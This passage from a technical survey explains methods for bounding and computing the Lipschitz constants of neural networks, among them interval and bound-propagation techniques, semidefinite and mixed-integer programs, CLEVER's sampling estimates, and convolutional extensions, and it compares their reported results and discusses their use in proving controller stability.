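Fast-Lip, a 2018 algorithm, uses interval reasoning. It passes ranges forward through the network to find the undecided neurons. It then multiplies the weight matrices together, using a slope range of 0 to 1 for each undecided neuron, to get a range for every entry of the Jacobian. Finally, it builds a matrix from the largest absolute value in each range, and the norm of that matrix is an upper bound on the local constant.

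Interval arithmetic is fast, but it ignores dependencies between quantities. Suppose the later layers multiply one neuron's output by d and another's by −d, where d is between −1 and 1. Both neurons have input weight 1. The first is undecided, with a slope s between 0 and 1, and the second is on, with slope 1. Their combined slope is ds − d. Interval arithmetic adds the ranges of ds and −d and gets −2 to 2, but ds − d equals −d(1 − s), which always lies between −1 and 1.

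RecurJac, the successor to Fast-Lip, keeps the link between ds and d when the sign of d is known, but uses plain intervals when it isn't. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, keep the link in both cases. If d ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U, they use

$$\frac{L\,(U-d)}{U-L} \;\le\; ds \;\le\; \frac{U\,(d-L)}{U-L}.$$

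The right-hand inequality holds because ds is never more than max(d, 0), and the straight line joining the ends of that graph lies above it. The left-hand inequality follows by symmetry. In the example, L = −1 and U = 1, so ds is at most (d + 1)/2 and ds − d is at most (1 − d)/2, which never exceeds 1. The lower line gives a lower bound of −1 in the same way, so the result is exact. Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines are tighter. Any other valid upper line lies above theirs everywhere between L and U.

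To bound a whole network, they apply the chain rule from the last layer to the first,

$$J_\ell = W_\ell, \qquad J_i = J_{i+1} D_i W_i,$$

where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs of layer i, and $D_i$ holds the neuron slopes. In the largest-entry norm, the constant for one output is the largest possible sum of the absolute values in $J_1$. The method first replaces each absolute value with a straight line above it. It then substitutes the expression for $J_1$ in terms of $J_2$, using the upper or lower line for each undecided neuron according to the sign of its coefficient, and continues until it reaches $J_\ell$, whose entries are known. The result is a single number. The ranges L and U that the lines require come from running the same procedure on parts of the network.

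The lines don't link the slopes of different neurons, so the bound for network B between −1 and 1 is still 2. Shi and colleagues therefore add branch and bound, cutting first at the neuron where they expect the largest improvement. As they describe it, however, a cut changes only the chosen neuron's range. Taken literally, this would keep the combination in which both of B's neurons are on, and the bound would stay at 2. Ruling out that combination requires also checking whether any input turns both neurons on.

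They compared the methods in the largest-entry norm on small regions around given inputs. On the smallest fully connected network, which had 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact local constant was 12.13 and their bound without cuts was 12.28. The next table gives results for larger networks. LipBaB and LipMIP, two exact methods described below, did not finish on these networks, so the table gives the upper bounds they had reached when time ran out.

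| Method | 64 neurons per layer | 128 neurons per layer | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 33.0 | 49.4 | 3,257 |
| RecurJac | 20.3 | 47.2 | 1,091 |
| Shi and colleagues, no cuts | 17.5 | 35.7 | 688 |
| Shi and colleagues, with cuts | 16.3 | 28.7 | 397 |
| LipBaB (unfinished) | 30.6 | 73.7 | 948 |
| LipMIP (unfinished) | 102.6 | 456.9 | 14,219 |

The new method also handled convolutional classifiers that were too large for the exact methods. For a six-layer network that sorts small photographs into 200 classes, the average bound was 25,096, compared with 714,189 for RecurJac's intervals and 87 million for the product bound. Each image took a little over two minutes. On a different set of photographs, a six-layer network still had an average bound of about a million. A bound that high is almost useless for certification, and nobody knows the true constants of these networks.

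The ranges for individual derivatives can be useful themselves, because they keep the sign that a Lipschitz constant discards. Shi and colleagues used them on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the network's confidence in a high income never falls as weekly working hours rise. The ranges from RecurJac were enough to prove this for 95.

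The sign of a controller's slope also matters, and the Lipschitz constant omits it. The small-gain test rejects the stable loop $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + 0.4\,\pi(x_k)$ with π(x) = −x, however tight the bound on the constant is. But if the slope of π is known to lie between −1.2 and −0.8, the slope of the whole loop lies between 0.72 and 0.88, which proves that the state converges to zero.

### Local information in a semidefinite program

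LipSDP assumes that every neuron's slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gives each neuron its own range, from α to β, and replaces LipSDP's inequality with

$$(\Delta h - \alpha\,\Delta z)(\beta\,\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

For a neuron that is always on, α and β are both 1. The left-hand side is then minus a square, so Δh must equal Δz. For a neuron that is always off, Δh must be zero. With these constraints, the program gives exactly 1 for network B on inputs between 1 and 2. Limiting the inputs also narrows the range of slopes for smooth activation functions. If a tanh neuron's input stays between 1 and 2, its slope is between 0.07 and 0.42, rather than between 0 and 1.

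The region is a ball of radius r around a chosen input. Like ECLipsE, the algorithm works through the layers one at a time and carries forward the summary matrix $M_{i-1}$. For neuron j of layer i it computes

$$L_j = \sqrt{\big(W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top\big)_{jj}},$$

which bounds how fast that neuron's input can change. If the neuron receives $v_j$ at the centre of the ball, it receives between $v_j - rL_j$ and $v_j + rL_j$ anywhere inside. When this range doesn't contain zero, a ReLU neuron is fixed. The algorithm uses the resulting slope ranges to choose the layer's multipliers, then moves on.

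Of the three versions, Acc chooses a multiplier for each neuron, Fast chooses one for each layer, and CF uses a closed formula instead of optimisation. The paper tested how their bounds change with the radius on a random network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons, which have a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. The product bound was 31 billion, and the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.00154.

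| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 | 2,201,000 | 20.6 million |
| 1 | 938,200 | 1,849,000 | 18.1 million |
| 1/5 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 12.0 million |
| 1/25 | 0.00903 | 67,540 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.00211 | 0.00693 | 2.7 million |
| 1/625 | 0.00221 | 0.00284 | 1.3 million |
| 1/3,125 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 | 0.6 million |

At the smallest radius, Acc and Fast match the lower bound to the precision given. But the bounds don't shrink smoothly, and Acc's drops by a factor of nine million between radius 1/5 and radius 1/25. At least some of this abruptness comes from the methods rather than the network, because Acc's bound at radius 1/25 shows that the true constant is at most 0.00903, which makes Fast's bound of 67,540 more than seven million times too high.

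This is probably because errors compound from layer to layer. If the bounds for the early layers are small, the ranges for the next layer are narrow, so more neurons are fixed and the later bounds stay small. If the early bounds are large, nearly every later neuron is undecided and the bounds keep growing. The drop never occurs with CF, probably because its formula widens the slope range of every neuron that is on to start at zero, which discards much of the local information.

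For a shallower network of five layers, Acc's bound fell less steeply, from 12.2 at radius 5 to 1.6 at radius 1/5 and 0.235 at radius 1/625, where it equalled the lower bound.

A local bound can also be looser than a global one. On the ReLU network with 25 layers of ten neurons from the previous section, Acc's local bound on a ball of radius 1 was 0.004, far below LipSDP's global bound of 26.2. On a similar network with 20 layers, Acc's bound was 16.6 and LipSDP's was 4.9. Acc chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, and on the second network this loosened the bound more than the local information tightened it. Since a global bound is valid on every region, one can compute both and use the smaller.

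Tight local bounds on small balls could be combined into a tight bound for a large region that the balls cover, if the region is convex. However, this can require a very large number of balls. For the 30-layer network, Acc's bound becomes useful somewhere between radius 1/5 and radius 1/25. With five inputs, covering a cube with sides of length 2 takes a grid of about 550 million balls of radius 1/25.

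*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) also uses a semidefinite program, but adds a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Its multipliers describe ReLUs more precisely than LipSDP's do. The program becomes intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first builds a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input. Fixed neurons make this reduction possible, because a neuron that is off can be deleted and one that is on acts linearly.

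### Computing the local constant exactly

LipMIP, the algorithm of Jordan and Dimakis, turns the search for the steepest region into a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints

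$$l\,(1-a) \le z \le u\,a$$

tie a to the sign of z. With a = 1 they say that z is between 0 and u, and with a = 0 that it is between l and 0.

The chain rule also multiplies derivatives by neuron states, and a product of two variables isn't linear. But if d is a derivative between L and U, and a is 0 or 1, then four linear inequalities define y = da exactly:

$$L\,a \le y \le U\,a, \qquad d - U(1-a) \le y \le d - L(1-a).$$

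The first pair forces y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second forces y to equal d when a = 1. Similar constraints handle absolute values, so a standard solver can maximise the gradient's norm, measured as either its largest absolute entry or the sum of its absolute entries. Solvers typically use branch and bound themselves. They let each a take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program, and branch on a variable that came out as a fraction. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

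Like the polynomial program of Chen and colleagues, LipMIP returns 2 for network B, because its constraints allow both neurons to be on at x = 0. The theorem that LipMIP is exact covers only networks in general position, so it doesn't apply to B. With a small negative bias on B's first neuron, LipMIP returns the correct value, 1.

On networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that tell handwritten ones from sevens, Jordan and Dimakis found that LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for regions where each pixel could change by at most 0.1. Networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons took 39 seconds on average. A comparison by Shi and colleagues suggests that LipMIP can't handle much larger networks. With 64 neurons per hidden layer, it hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound was three times the product bound. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz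 constant estimation problem* (2024) uses a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. Its solutions give upper and lower bounds, and the paper sets out conditions under which these equal the true constant.

LipBaB applies branch and bound directly to the input region, using interval bounds like Fast-Lip's. Each region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape defined by linear inequalities, and each cut adds one inequality. After a cut, LipBaB uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies all the inequalities, which rules out impossible activation patterns. The same check often shows that the cut has fixed other neurons. If the original region contains p linear regions, the search creates at most 2p − 1 subregions. LipBaB supports the Euclidean norm as well as LipMIP's two norms, and it can compute the global constant by starting with every neuron undecided.

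LipBaB handles network B correctly in theory because its strict inequalities exclude x = 0, but solvers accept tiny violations of these inequalities in practice. The LipBaB paper warns that in very rare cases the solver may accept an impossible pattern and the result may be too high.

The largest network in the LipBaB experiments had ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, and each input ranged from 0 to 0.1. In the Euclidean norm, the algorithm produced a first bound of 139.8 in 0.2 seconds. After 19 seconds the bound was 30.7, which was guaranteed to be at most twice the true constant. The exact value, 19.5, took 79 seconds. The bound at 19 seconds would be good enough for many stability proofs.

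The main recent addition is by Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, who extends LipBaB to any network made of continuous piecewise linear functions. These include max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, and GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of neuron outputs. Splittgerber measured how the size of the region affects a GroupSort network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons, trained to predict the quality of wine:

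| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

For this network, restricting the inputs mainly speeds up the computation. Computing the constant on the smallest region was more than 70 times faster than computing it globally, but the constant was only about a fifth lower.

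The computation for a ReLU network of the same shape hadn't finished after 12 hours when the inputs were unrestricted. For a ReLU network with 44 hidden neurons that predicts demand for shared bicycles, the computation took almost 11 hours, and for its GroupSort counterpart it was still running after 24. LipBaB needed little more than a minute for a network with 90 neurons on a small region. The networks and computers were different, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to the running time. The number of linear regions inside the chosen set probably matters more.

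### Proving that the state stays in the region

A local bound holds only while the state is in the region, and the proof that the state stays there usually relies on the bound. One way to avoid this circularity is to choose a region that the state can't leave in one step.

For example, the controller π in the loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.4\,\pi(x_k)$ might have π(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant bounded by 1 for states between −1 and 1, but only by 2 for states between −3 and 3. If the current state is between −1 and 1, the next one is at most 0.9 times as large in magnitude, so the trajectory stays in that range and the local bound applies at every later step. For a trajectory that starts at 2, only the weaker bound is available. It gives a factor of 1.3, which doesn't show that the state shrinks.

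Disturbances make the choice of region harder. Suppose that wind or sensor noise can shift the state by up to w at each step. If L(r) is the bound for states between −r and r, the state stays in that range provided that

$$(0.5 + 0.4\,L(r))\,r + w \le r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(r) \le 1.25 - 2.5\,\frac{w}{r}.$$

With w = 0.1 and r = 1, the limit on L(r) is 1, so the proof barely works. With r = 0.2, the limit is zero, and only a controller that always issues the same command could meet it. A smaller region gives a smaller constant but leaves less room for the disturbance, so an engineer can't rely on a bound that becomes tight only on a ball smaller than the disturbances.

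With several state variables, the shape of the region matters too. A box that limits a pendulum's angle and speed separately is a natural choice, but a pendulum at the maximum angle that is still swinging outwards will leave the box at the next step, even under a good controller. Engineers usually handle this by computing the Lipschitz bound on the box, using it to show that a Lyapunov function decreases there, and certifying only a level set that fits inside the box. If the proof fails, they can shrink the box and recompute the bound, but this also shrinks the certified region.

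## How large is the gap between bounds and true constants on real networks?

For a large trained network, the only gap anyone can measure is the ratio of an upper bound to the best lower bound, and this ratio combines two unknown errors:

$$\frac{\text{upper bound}}{\text{best lower bound}} = \frac{\text{upper bound}}{L}\times\frac{L}{\text{best lower bound}}.$$

If the upper bound is 100 times the largest slope found by search, the bound could be 100 times too high, or it could be nearly exact and the search missed the steepest regions.

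On a tiny network, the upper bound's overestimate can be measured separately from the lower bound's underestimate. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 45 points from three overlapping clusters. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a million points covering the whole input square. A square with sides twice as long also gave 144.2. The product bound was 389.1. With only two inputs, a million points are unlikely to have missed a much steeper spot, so the product bound is about 2.7 times too high and the maximum at the training points is about 6% too low.

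### Finding a good lower bound

Sampling Jacobian norms usually gives a better lower bound than sampling slopes between pairs of inputs, because a Jacobian norm covers every direction and a pair tests only one. In d input dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/√d of the gradient's length. On a small network with 40 input dimensions, trained for 50,000 epochs, Khromov and Singh obtained lower bounds of 19.4 from Jacobians and 8.8 from pairs of training points.

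Software can return too steep a slope at a kink, as PyTorch did in the first section, so a sampled norm is a valid lower bound only where the network is differentiable. Random points almost never land on a kink, but real data might. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − y) has a kink wherever x = y, and neighbouring pixels in an image often have equal values.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer that needs no sampling. The true constant is at least half of $\|W_2W_1\|$, the norm of the network with its ReLUs removed. The proof moves along the input direction that $W_2W_1$ stretches most. Far out in one direction, some of the neurons are on, and far out in the opposite direction, the rest are on, apart from any that don't respond to this movement.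 The two slopes add up to the slope without ReLUs, so at least one of them must be at least half as large. The bound is 2/2 = 1 for network B, which is exact, and 0 for network A, which is trivial.

This partly justifies the comparison in the original LipSDP paper, which treated the full norm as a lower bound. If LipSDP's bound nearly equals $\|W_2W_1\|$ on a network with one hidden layer, it is at most about twice the true constant. The argument fails with two hidden layers, because a network can then be constant even if the same network without ReLUs is not.

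Gradient ascent is an alternative to sampling for networks with smooth activation functions. Luo and colleagues describe using Adam, a standard training algorithm, to adjust the input until the gradient norm stops rising. This needs second derivatives, and it can stop at a local maximum. For ReLU networks, the Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so most studies sample instead.

### CLEVER and the dispute over it

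Sampled slopes can only be too low, so it is tempting to extrapolate from them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers with a method called CLEVER. It estimates the local constant of the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival class, in a ball around one image:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and record the largest gradient norm among them.
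2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the local constant.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a stable shape after rescaling, only three families of shapes are possible. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end:

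$$P(\text{maximum} \le y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right] \quad\text{for } y < a.$$

Here b sets the distribution's width, c sets its shape, and a is the value that no sample can exceed. The CLEVER score is the margin at the image divided by the estimate of a. It estimates how far the image can move before the network assigns it to the rival class.

Weng and colleagues found that the fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images, but the test only checks the fit in the range where there are samples. The network in the first section is flat except in one corner of a cube, so nearly every sample has a gradient of zero, and a curve fitted to those zeros would not reveal the slope of 316 in the corner.

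A better check uses attacks, which search for a small change that makes the classifier err. If an attack succeeds at a shorter distance than the CLEVER score, the estimated constant was too low. In Euclidean distance, this happened for at most 4% of images on two large classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet-50. On Inception-v3, also a large classifier, it happened for 15% to 25%, depending on the rival class. The true rates may be higher, because the attack could have missed some errors.

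The same experiments show that slopes between pairs of points can badly underestimate the constant when a network has many inputs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, an older method that extrapolates such slopes gave an average score of 9.9, although attacks succeeded at an average distance of 2.4. Its estimates of the constant must therefore have been too low by a factor of roughly four or more. CLEVER's average score for the same classifier was 1.3.

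Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In the paper's counterexample, a staircase function rounds each input to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary network. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER would rate it as extremely robust.

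A staircase function has jumps and hence no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose a function of one input has ramps that take up a billionth of each step. Its average slope is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is a billion, but there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples would miss the ramps. Rounding can have a similar effect, for example when the slope of a sigmoid becomes too small to store, and CLEVER gives no warning in either case.

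Six months later, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that their method is for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the staircase can compute gradients as if it weren't there. They tested this on DenseNet-121, a classifier with 121 layers, after adding steps that hide gradients. With the second most likely class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so hiding the gradients no longer made the network look safer.

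That answers the staircase example only because the designer knew where the staircase was. It doesn't show how to detect an unknown steep spot, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a guarantee.

The staircase example also matters for controllers, because a digital sensor rounds its readings. With the jumps from rounding included, the controller would have no finite Lipschitz constant. The usual remedy is to treat the rounding error as a small disturbance and bound the network without it.

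### Depth, training and width

Khromov and Singh compared the product bound with the largest Jacobian norm at sampled training inputs, on networks trained without any limit on their steepness. The gap was widest for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its product bound exceeded the sampled value by about 40 orders of magnitude, or an average factor of about six per layer. Even before training, its product bound was around 10²⁷.

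Some of this gap could come from sampling. One experiment on ResNet-18, a smaller relative, averaged pairs of the 1,000 photographs with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at the blended images were higher, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarial and unusual inputs also raised the lower bound only slightly in tests on smaller datasets. These tests don't rule out a much steeper point in the 150,528-dimensional input space. Still, a factor of 10⁴⁰ is what one would expect from a modest error compounded over 50 layers, so the product bound almost certainly accounts for most of the gap.

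Sampling at this scale also requires a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating the Jacobian at all 1.2 million training photographs would take almost as much as training the network once, so they used a subset of 200,000.

They studied depth on small networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer and fitted power laws to the results. According to those fits, going from two to five hidden layers multiplies each quantity by roughly these factors:

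| | Product bound | Largest sampled norm | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3 | 0.10 | 13 |
| After training | 21 | 6.4 | 3.3 |

The gap widens with depth in both rows, but for different reasons. In untrained networks, the sampled slope falls with depth while the product bound hardly changes. In trained networks, both rise with depth, but the product bound rises faster. Extending these fits to 50 layers would be risky.

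Training makes networks much steeper, but its effect on the ratio of the product bound to the sampled norm varies. For a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, the sampled norm grew 63-fold during training and the product bound 66-fold, so the ratio barely changed. With 65,536 neurons, the sampled norm grew 40-fold but the product bound only tenfold, so the ratio fell by a factor of four. For ResNet-50, the fitted curves imply that the ratio rose over the last 30 of 90 passes through the data, as the product bound grew almost 20-fold and the sampled norm only about 1.2-fold.

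In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose with width until the number of weights roughly matched the number of training images, and then fell. This is probably because a network with barely enough weights to fit the data can only do so with a function that changes sharply, while a larger network can fit the same data more smoothly. Shuffling more of the training labels also makes the function steeper until the network can no longer memorise them, and then the function becomes flatter.

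All of these networks were classifiers, which tend to be steepest at the boundary between two classes. Training images often lie near such a boundary, which would explain why sampling at them works so well. A controller that outputs a smooth command has no class boundaries, so sampling at its training states may work less well. Khromov and Singh list reinforcement learning, which is often used to train controllers, as a setting still to be examined.

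### What theory says about random networks

Mathematicians can estimate the true constant without sampling when a network's weights are random. Training usually starts from random weights, so these results describe untrained networks. The network has d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N neurons each. The hidden layers' weights are Gaussian with variance 2/N, which preserves a signal's average squared length from layer to layer, and the output weights have variance 1.

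With one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues proved that the Euclidean constant is very likely to be close to √d, up to a fixed factor, whatever the width and the biases. For deeper networks their bounds were far apart:

$$\tfrac14\sqrt d \;\le\; L(f) \;\le\; C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\,\sqrt d,$$

where C is a fixed number. The factor $(3\sqrt2)^L$ is about 1.9 million for ten hidden layers, and the theorem left open whether random networks really become that steep.

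They don't, at least if they are wide and have no biases. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that the constant is then

$$L(f) \approx \sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of only 1.8, and going to 100 raises it by 2.4. The exponential factor came from the earlier proof technique.

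The product bound does grow exponentially on the same networks. A wide square matrix with these weights has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.83, although it leaves the length of a typical signal nearly unchanged once the ReLUs have acted. The first matrix contributes about √2 and the last about √N. The product bound is therefore too high by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}\;\cdot\; 2.83^{\,L-1},$$

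ignoring fixed factors and the slow growth with ln L. The cause is misalignment between the layers. The small trained networks of Scaman and Virmaux had a similar rate. Between four and ten layers, their gap widened by a factor of about 2.5 per layer.

The choice of norm affects both the constant and how well sampling estimates it. Dirksen and colleagues show that if we measure a change in the input by its largest entry, the constant grows like d instead of √d, so for an image with 3,072 numbers it is about 55 times the Euclidean constant. In both norms, the slope at a single arbitrary point is close to the maximum, apart from the factor $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. But if we measure the change by the sum of its absolute entries, the slope at one point is the largest entry of the gradient, about 4 for 3,072 inputs, while the constant still grows like √d, which is about 55. A few random samples could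 then underestimate the constant by a factor of ten or more.

With biases, there is still a gap in the theory. The lower bound stays the same, because adding biases can never reduce the constant of a ReLU network. Far from the origin, the signals are so large that the biases hardly matter, and the network has all the slopes of its bias-free version. For common bias distributions, the upper bound is

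$$\sqrt d\,\big(\sqrt L + \sqrt{\ln N}\big)$$

up to a fixed factor. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, this expression is about three times the lower one.

These theorems require very wide networks. The matching bounds without biases need the width N to exceed a fixed multiple of $dL^6\ln(eL)$. If that multiple were 1, a network with four inputs and three hidden layers would need about 6,100 neurons per layer, and one with ten inputs and ten hidden layers would need 33 million. The theorems also do not cover the network after training, when Khromov and Singh found it can be dozens of times steeper than before training.

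### Testing the methods on known answers

The most direct way to test an estimation method is to run it on trained networks whose Lipschitz constant is known. In *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) observed that papers mostly compare methods with one another, and wrote that no benchmark with known constants existed. They proposed a way to build ReLU networks whose constant is exactly 1.

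Each layer in the construction preserves the length of vectors in one direction and shrinks all others. It maps that direction to the one the next layer preserves, and the resulting vector has no negative entries, so the ReLU doesn't change it. An input along the first layer's preserved direction keeps its full length through the whole network, so the constant is at least 1. The constant is also at most 1, because every weight matrix has norm 1.

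The tests covered networks of various widths and depths. SeqLip's estimates were close to the true constant when it used a genetic search, which evolves candidate activation patterns. With a greedy search, they often fell below the true constant and so were not upper bounds. Random sampling became less accurate with more inputs, but depth did not affect its accuracy.

However, the construction makes the product bound exact. Any correct method that is at least as tight as the product bound must also return 1, so the test can't show how loose a method is on ordinary networks. It can only expose results that are too low, and not reliably. The LipSDP version that Piat and colleagues ran, LipSDP-Network, passed even though Pauli and colleagues had already disproved its extra inequality. Piat and colleagues warn that their networks are an unusually easy class and that good results on them give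 a biased picture.

They also tried to train more typical networks to have a chosen Lipschitz constant. Their algorithm alternates between searching for the input where the network's slope is steepest and adjusting the weights until the slope there matches the target. On networks with six layers of 30 neurons, the measured constants followed the targets. However, the search may stop before it finds the steepest slope, so the true constants could be higher. By contrast, the constants of Pintore and Després's networks for approximating x² are known exactly.

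A more informative test set would consist of trained networks, including controllers with their biases and stated operating regions. For the small networks, an exact method such as LipBaB could compute the true constant in each norm. For the large ones, the set could record the best lower bound and the input where it occurs. Computing a single Jacobian at that input would then confirm the lower bound and disprove any smaller claimed upper bound.

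## Do the methods carry over to convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks?

Most of the methods carry over with changes, but attention is an exception. Convolutional layers are linear, so they have a finite global constant, and the methods for fully connected networks apply to them in principle. Recurrent networks run the same layer at every time step. Their constant is finite for any fixed number of steps, but it can grow without limit as the number of steps increases. Standard attention has no finite global constant, so any bound on it has to assume a limit on its inputs.

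### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, one for each channel, and hidden layers often have dozens of channels. Unrolling rewrites the layer as an ordinary weight matrix, but the matrix is huge. One network in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (Sulehman and Mu, 2024) has a layer with a 5 × 5 filter, five input channels and five output channels, so it has 625 weights. Its unrolled matrix has 2,000 rows and 2,880 columns, or 5.76 million entries, and more than 95% of them are zero.

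The product bound needs only the spectral norm of this matrix. Power iteration only approaches this norm from below, but Fourier methods can compute it from the filter. They rely on the fact that a convolution changes the size of a wave but not its frequency. For example, the filter (1, −1) subtracts neighbouring pixels. It turns a constant signal into 0 and doubles a signal that alternates between 1 and −1, so its norm is 2. (The filter's length as a list of numbers is only √2, so that isn't a valid shortcut.)

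With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels, 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each replace one matrix with 65,536 rows.

This calculation is exact for images whose edges wrap around. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead, and then the result can be too low. For a row of three pixels with the filter (1, −1) and a zero before the first pixel, the true norm is 1.80, but the wrap-around calculation gives 1.73. Adding enough zeros to the row that the filter never covers both ends at once makes the result a valid upper bound. Here one zero is enough, and the calculation on four pixels gives 2.

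Gram iteration then bounds the singular values of the small matrices from above. It applies the trace formula from the section on the product bound to each frequency. With 64 channels, the result is at most 7% too high after five rounds of squaring and 0.2% after ten.

### Tighter bounds for convolutional networks

The semidefinite program LipSDP would need a matrix with 5,664 rows for the small digit classifier that contains the layer above. Sulehman and Mu estimated that their machine, with 120 GB of memory, could handle about 1,400 rows.

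A way around this is to treat the network as a dynamical system, as Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) do in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. Each layer is one time step, and the state is the difference between two signals passing through the network. The method looks for quadratic functions $V_0, \dots, V_\ell$ of this difference that never increase from one layer to the next:

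$$\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2 = V_0 \ge V_1 \ge \cdots \ge V_\ell = \|\Delta y\|^2.$$

The number γ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The argument resembles a Lyapunov proof, with depth in place of time. For a fully connected network, the argument gives exactly LipSDP's bound.

For a convolution, the method adds a second dynamical system that sweeps across the image. A filter three pixels wide needs only the current pixel and a memory of the previous two, so the same small matrix inequality applies at every position. The size of this inequality depends on the filter and the number of channels, but not on the size of the image. For the 5 × 5 layer above, it has 50 rows, compared with 4,880 for the unrolled version.

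The smaller inequality makes the bound somewhat looser, because the method uses the same quadratic function at every pixel and treats the image as if it had no edges. The method also covers pooling layers, which replace each small patch of an image with its maximum or average, and residual layers, which have skip connections. Pauli and colleagues compared their bounds with lower bounds found by search:

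| Network | Lower bound | Their bound | Product bound | Their bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual, fully connected | 13.3 | 13.6 | 26.0 | 1.02 |
| 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 3.39 | 6.73 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers | 5.08 | 22.2 | 55.2 | 4.4 |
| 18-layer residual, convolutional | 15.3 | 101 | 343 | 6.6 |
| 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 31.1 | 1,273 | 2,057 | 41 |

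The last network classifies small colour photographs and the others classify handwritten digits. The first row is one of the best results for any trained deep network, because it determines the true constant to within about 2%. The convolutional rows are harder to interpret, since the search may have missed inputs where the network is steeper. The third and fifth networks were too large to analyse whole, so the method bounded them in pieces and multiplied the results. This took more than seven hours for the fifth network. LipLT, the much faster formula based on splitting each ReLU, gave a better bound of 787 for the same network.

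In one comparison, the new method's shortcut for convolutions gave a bound about 8% looser than LipSDP on unrolled layers. The network was LeNet-5, an early image classifier, trained here on colour photographs. Bounding it in pieces gave 107.7 with the new method and 99.8 with LipSDP, even though LipSDP had to cut the network into more pieces.

Sulehman and Mu split the image as well as the layers. They divide a block's output into a d × d grid and, for each cell, keep only the patch of the input that can affect it. This gives d² small networks, which separate processors can analyse with LipSDP at the same time. If the constants of these networks are $L_{ij}$, the paper's bound for the whole block is

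$$\Big(\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

On random networks with seven convolutional layers, the method cut LipSDP's running time by 55% on average compared with splitting by layers alone. For the trained digit classifier, it computed a bound of 65.84 in 864 seconds, while the product bound was 91.31. For a deeper network trained on colour photographs, it computed a bound of 1.48 million in 445 seconds, while the product bound was 373 million.

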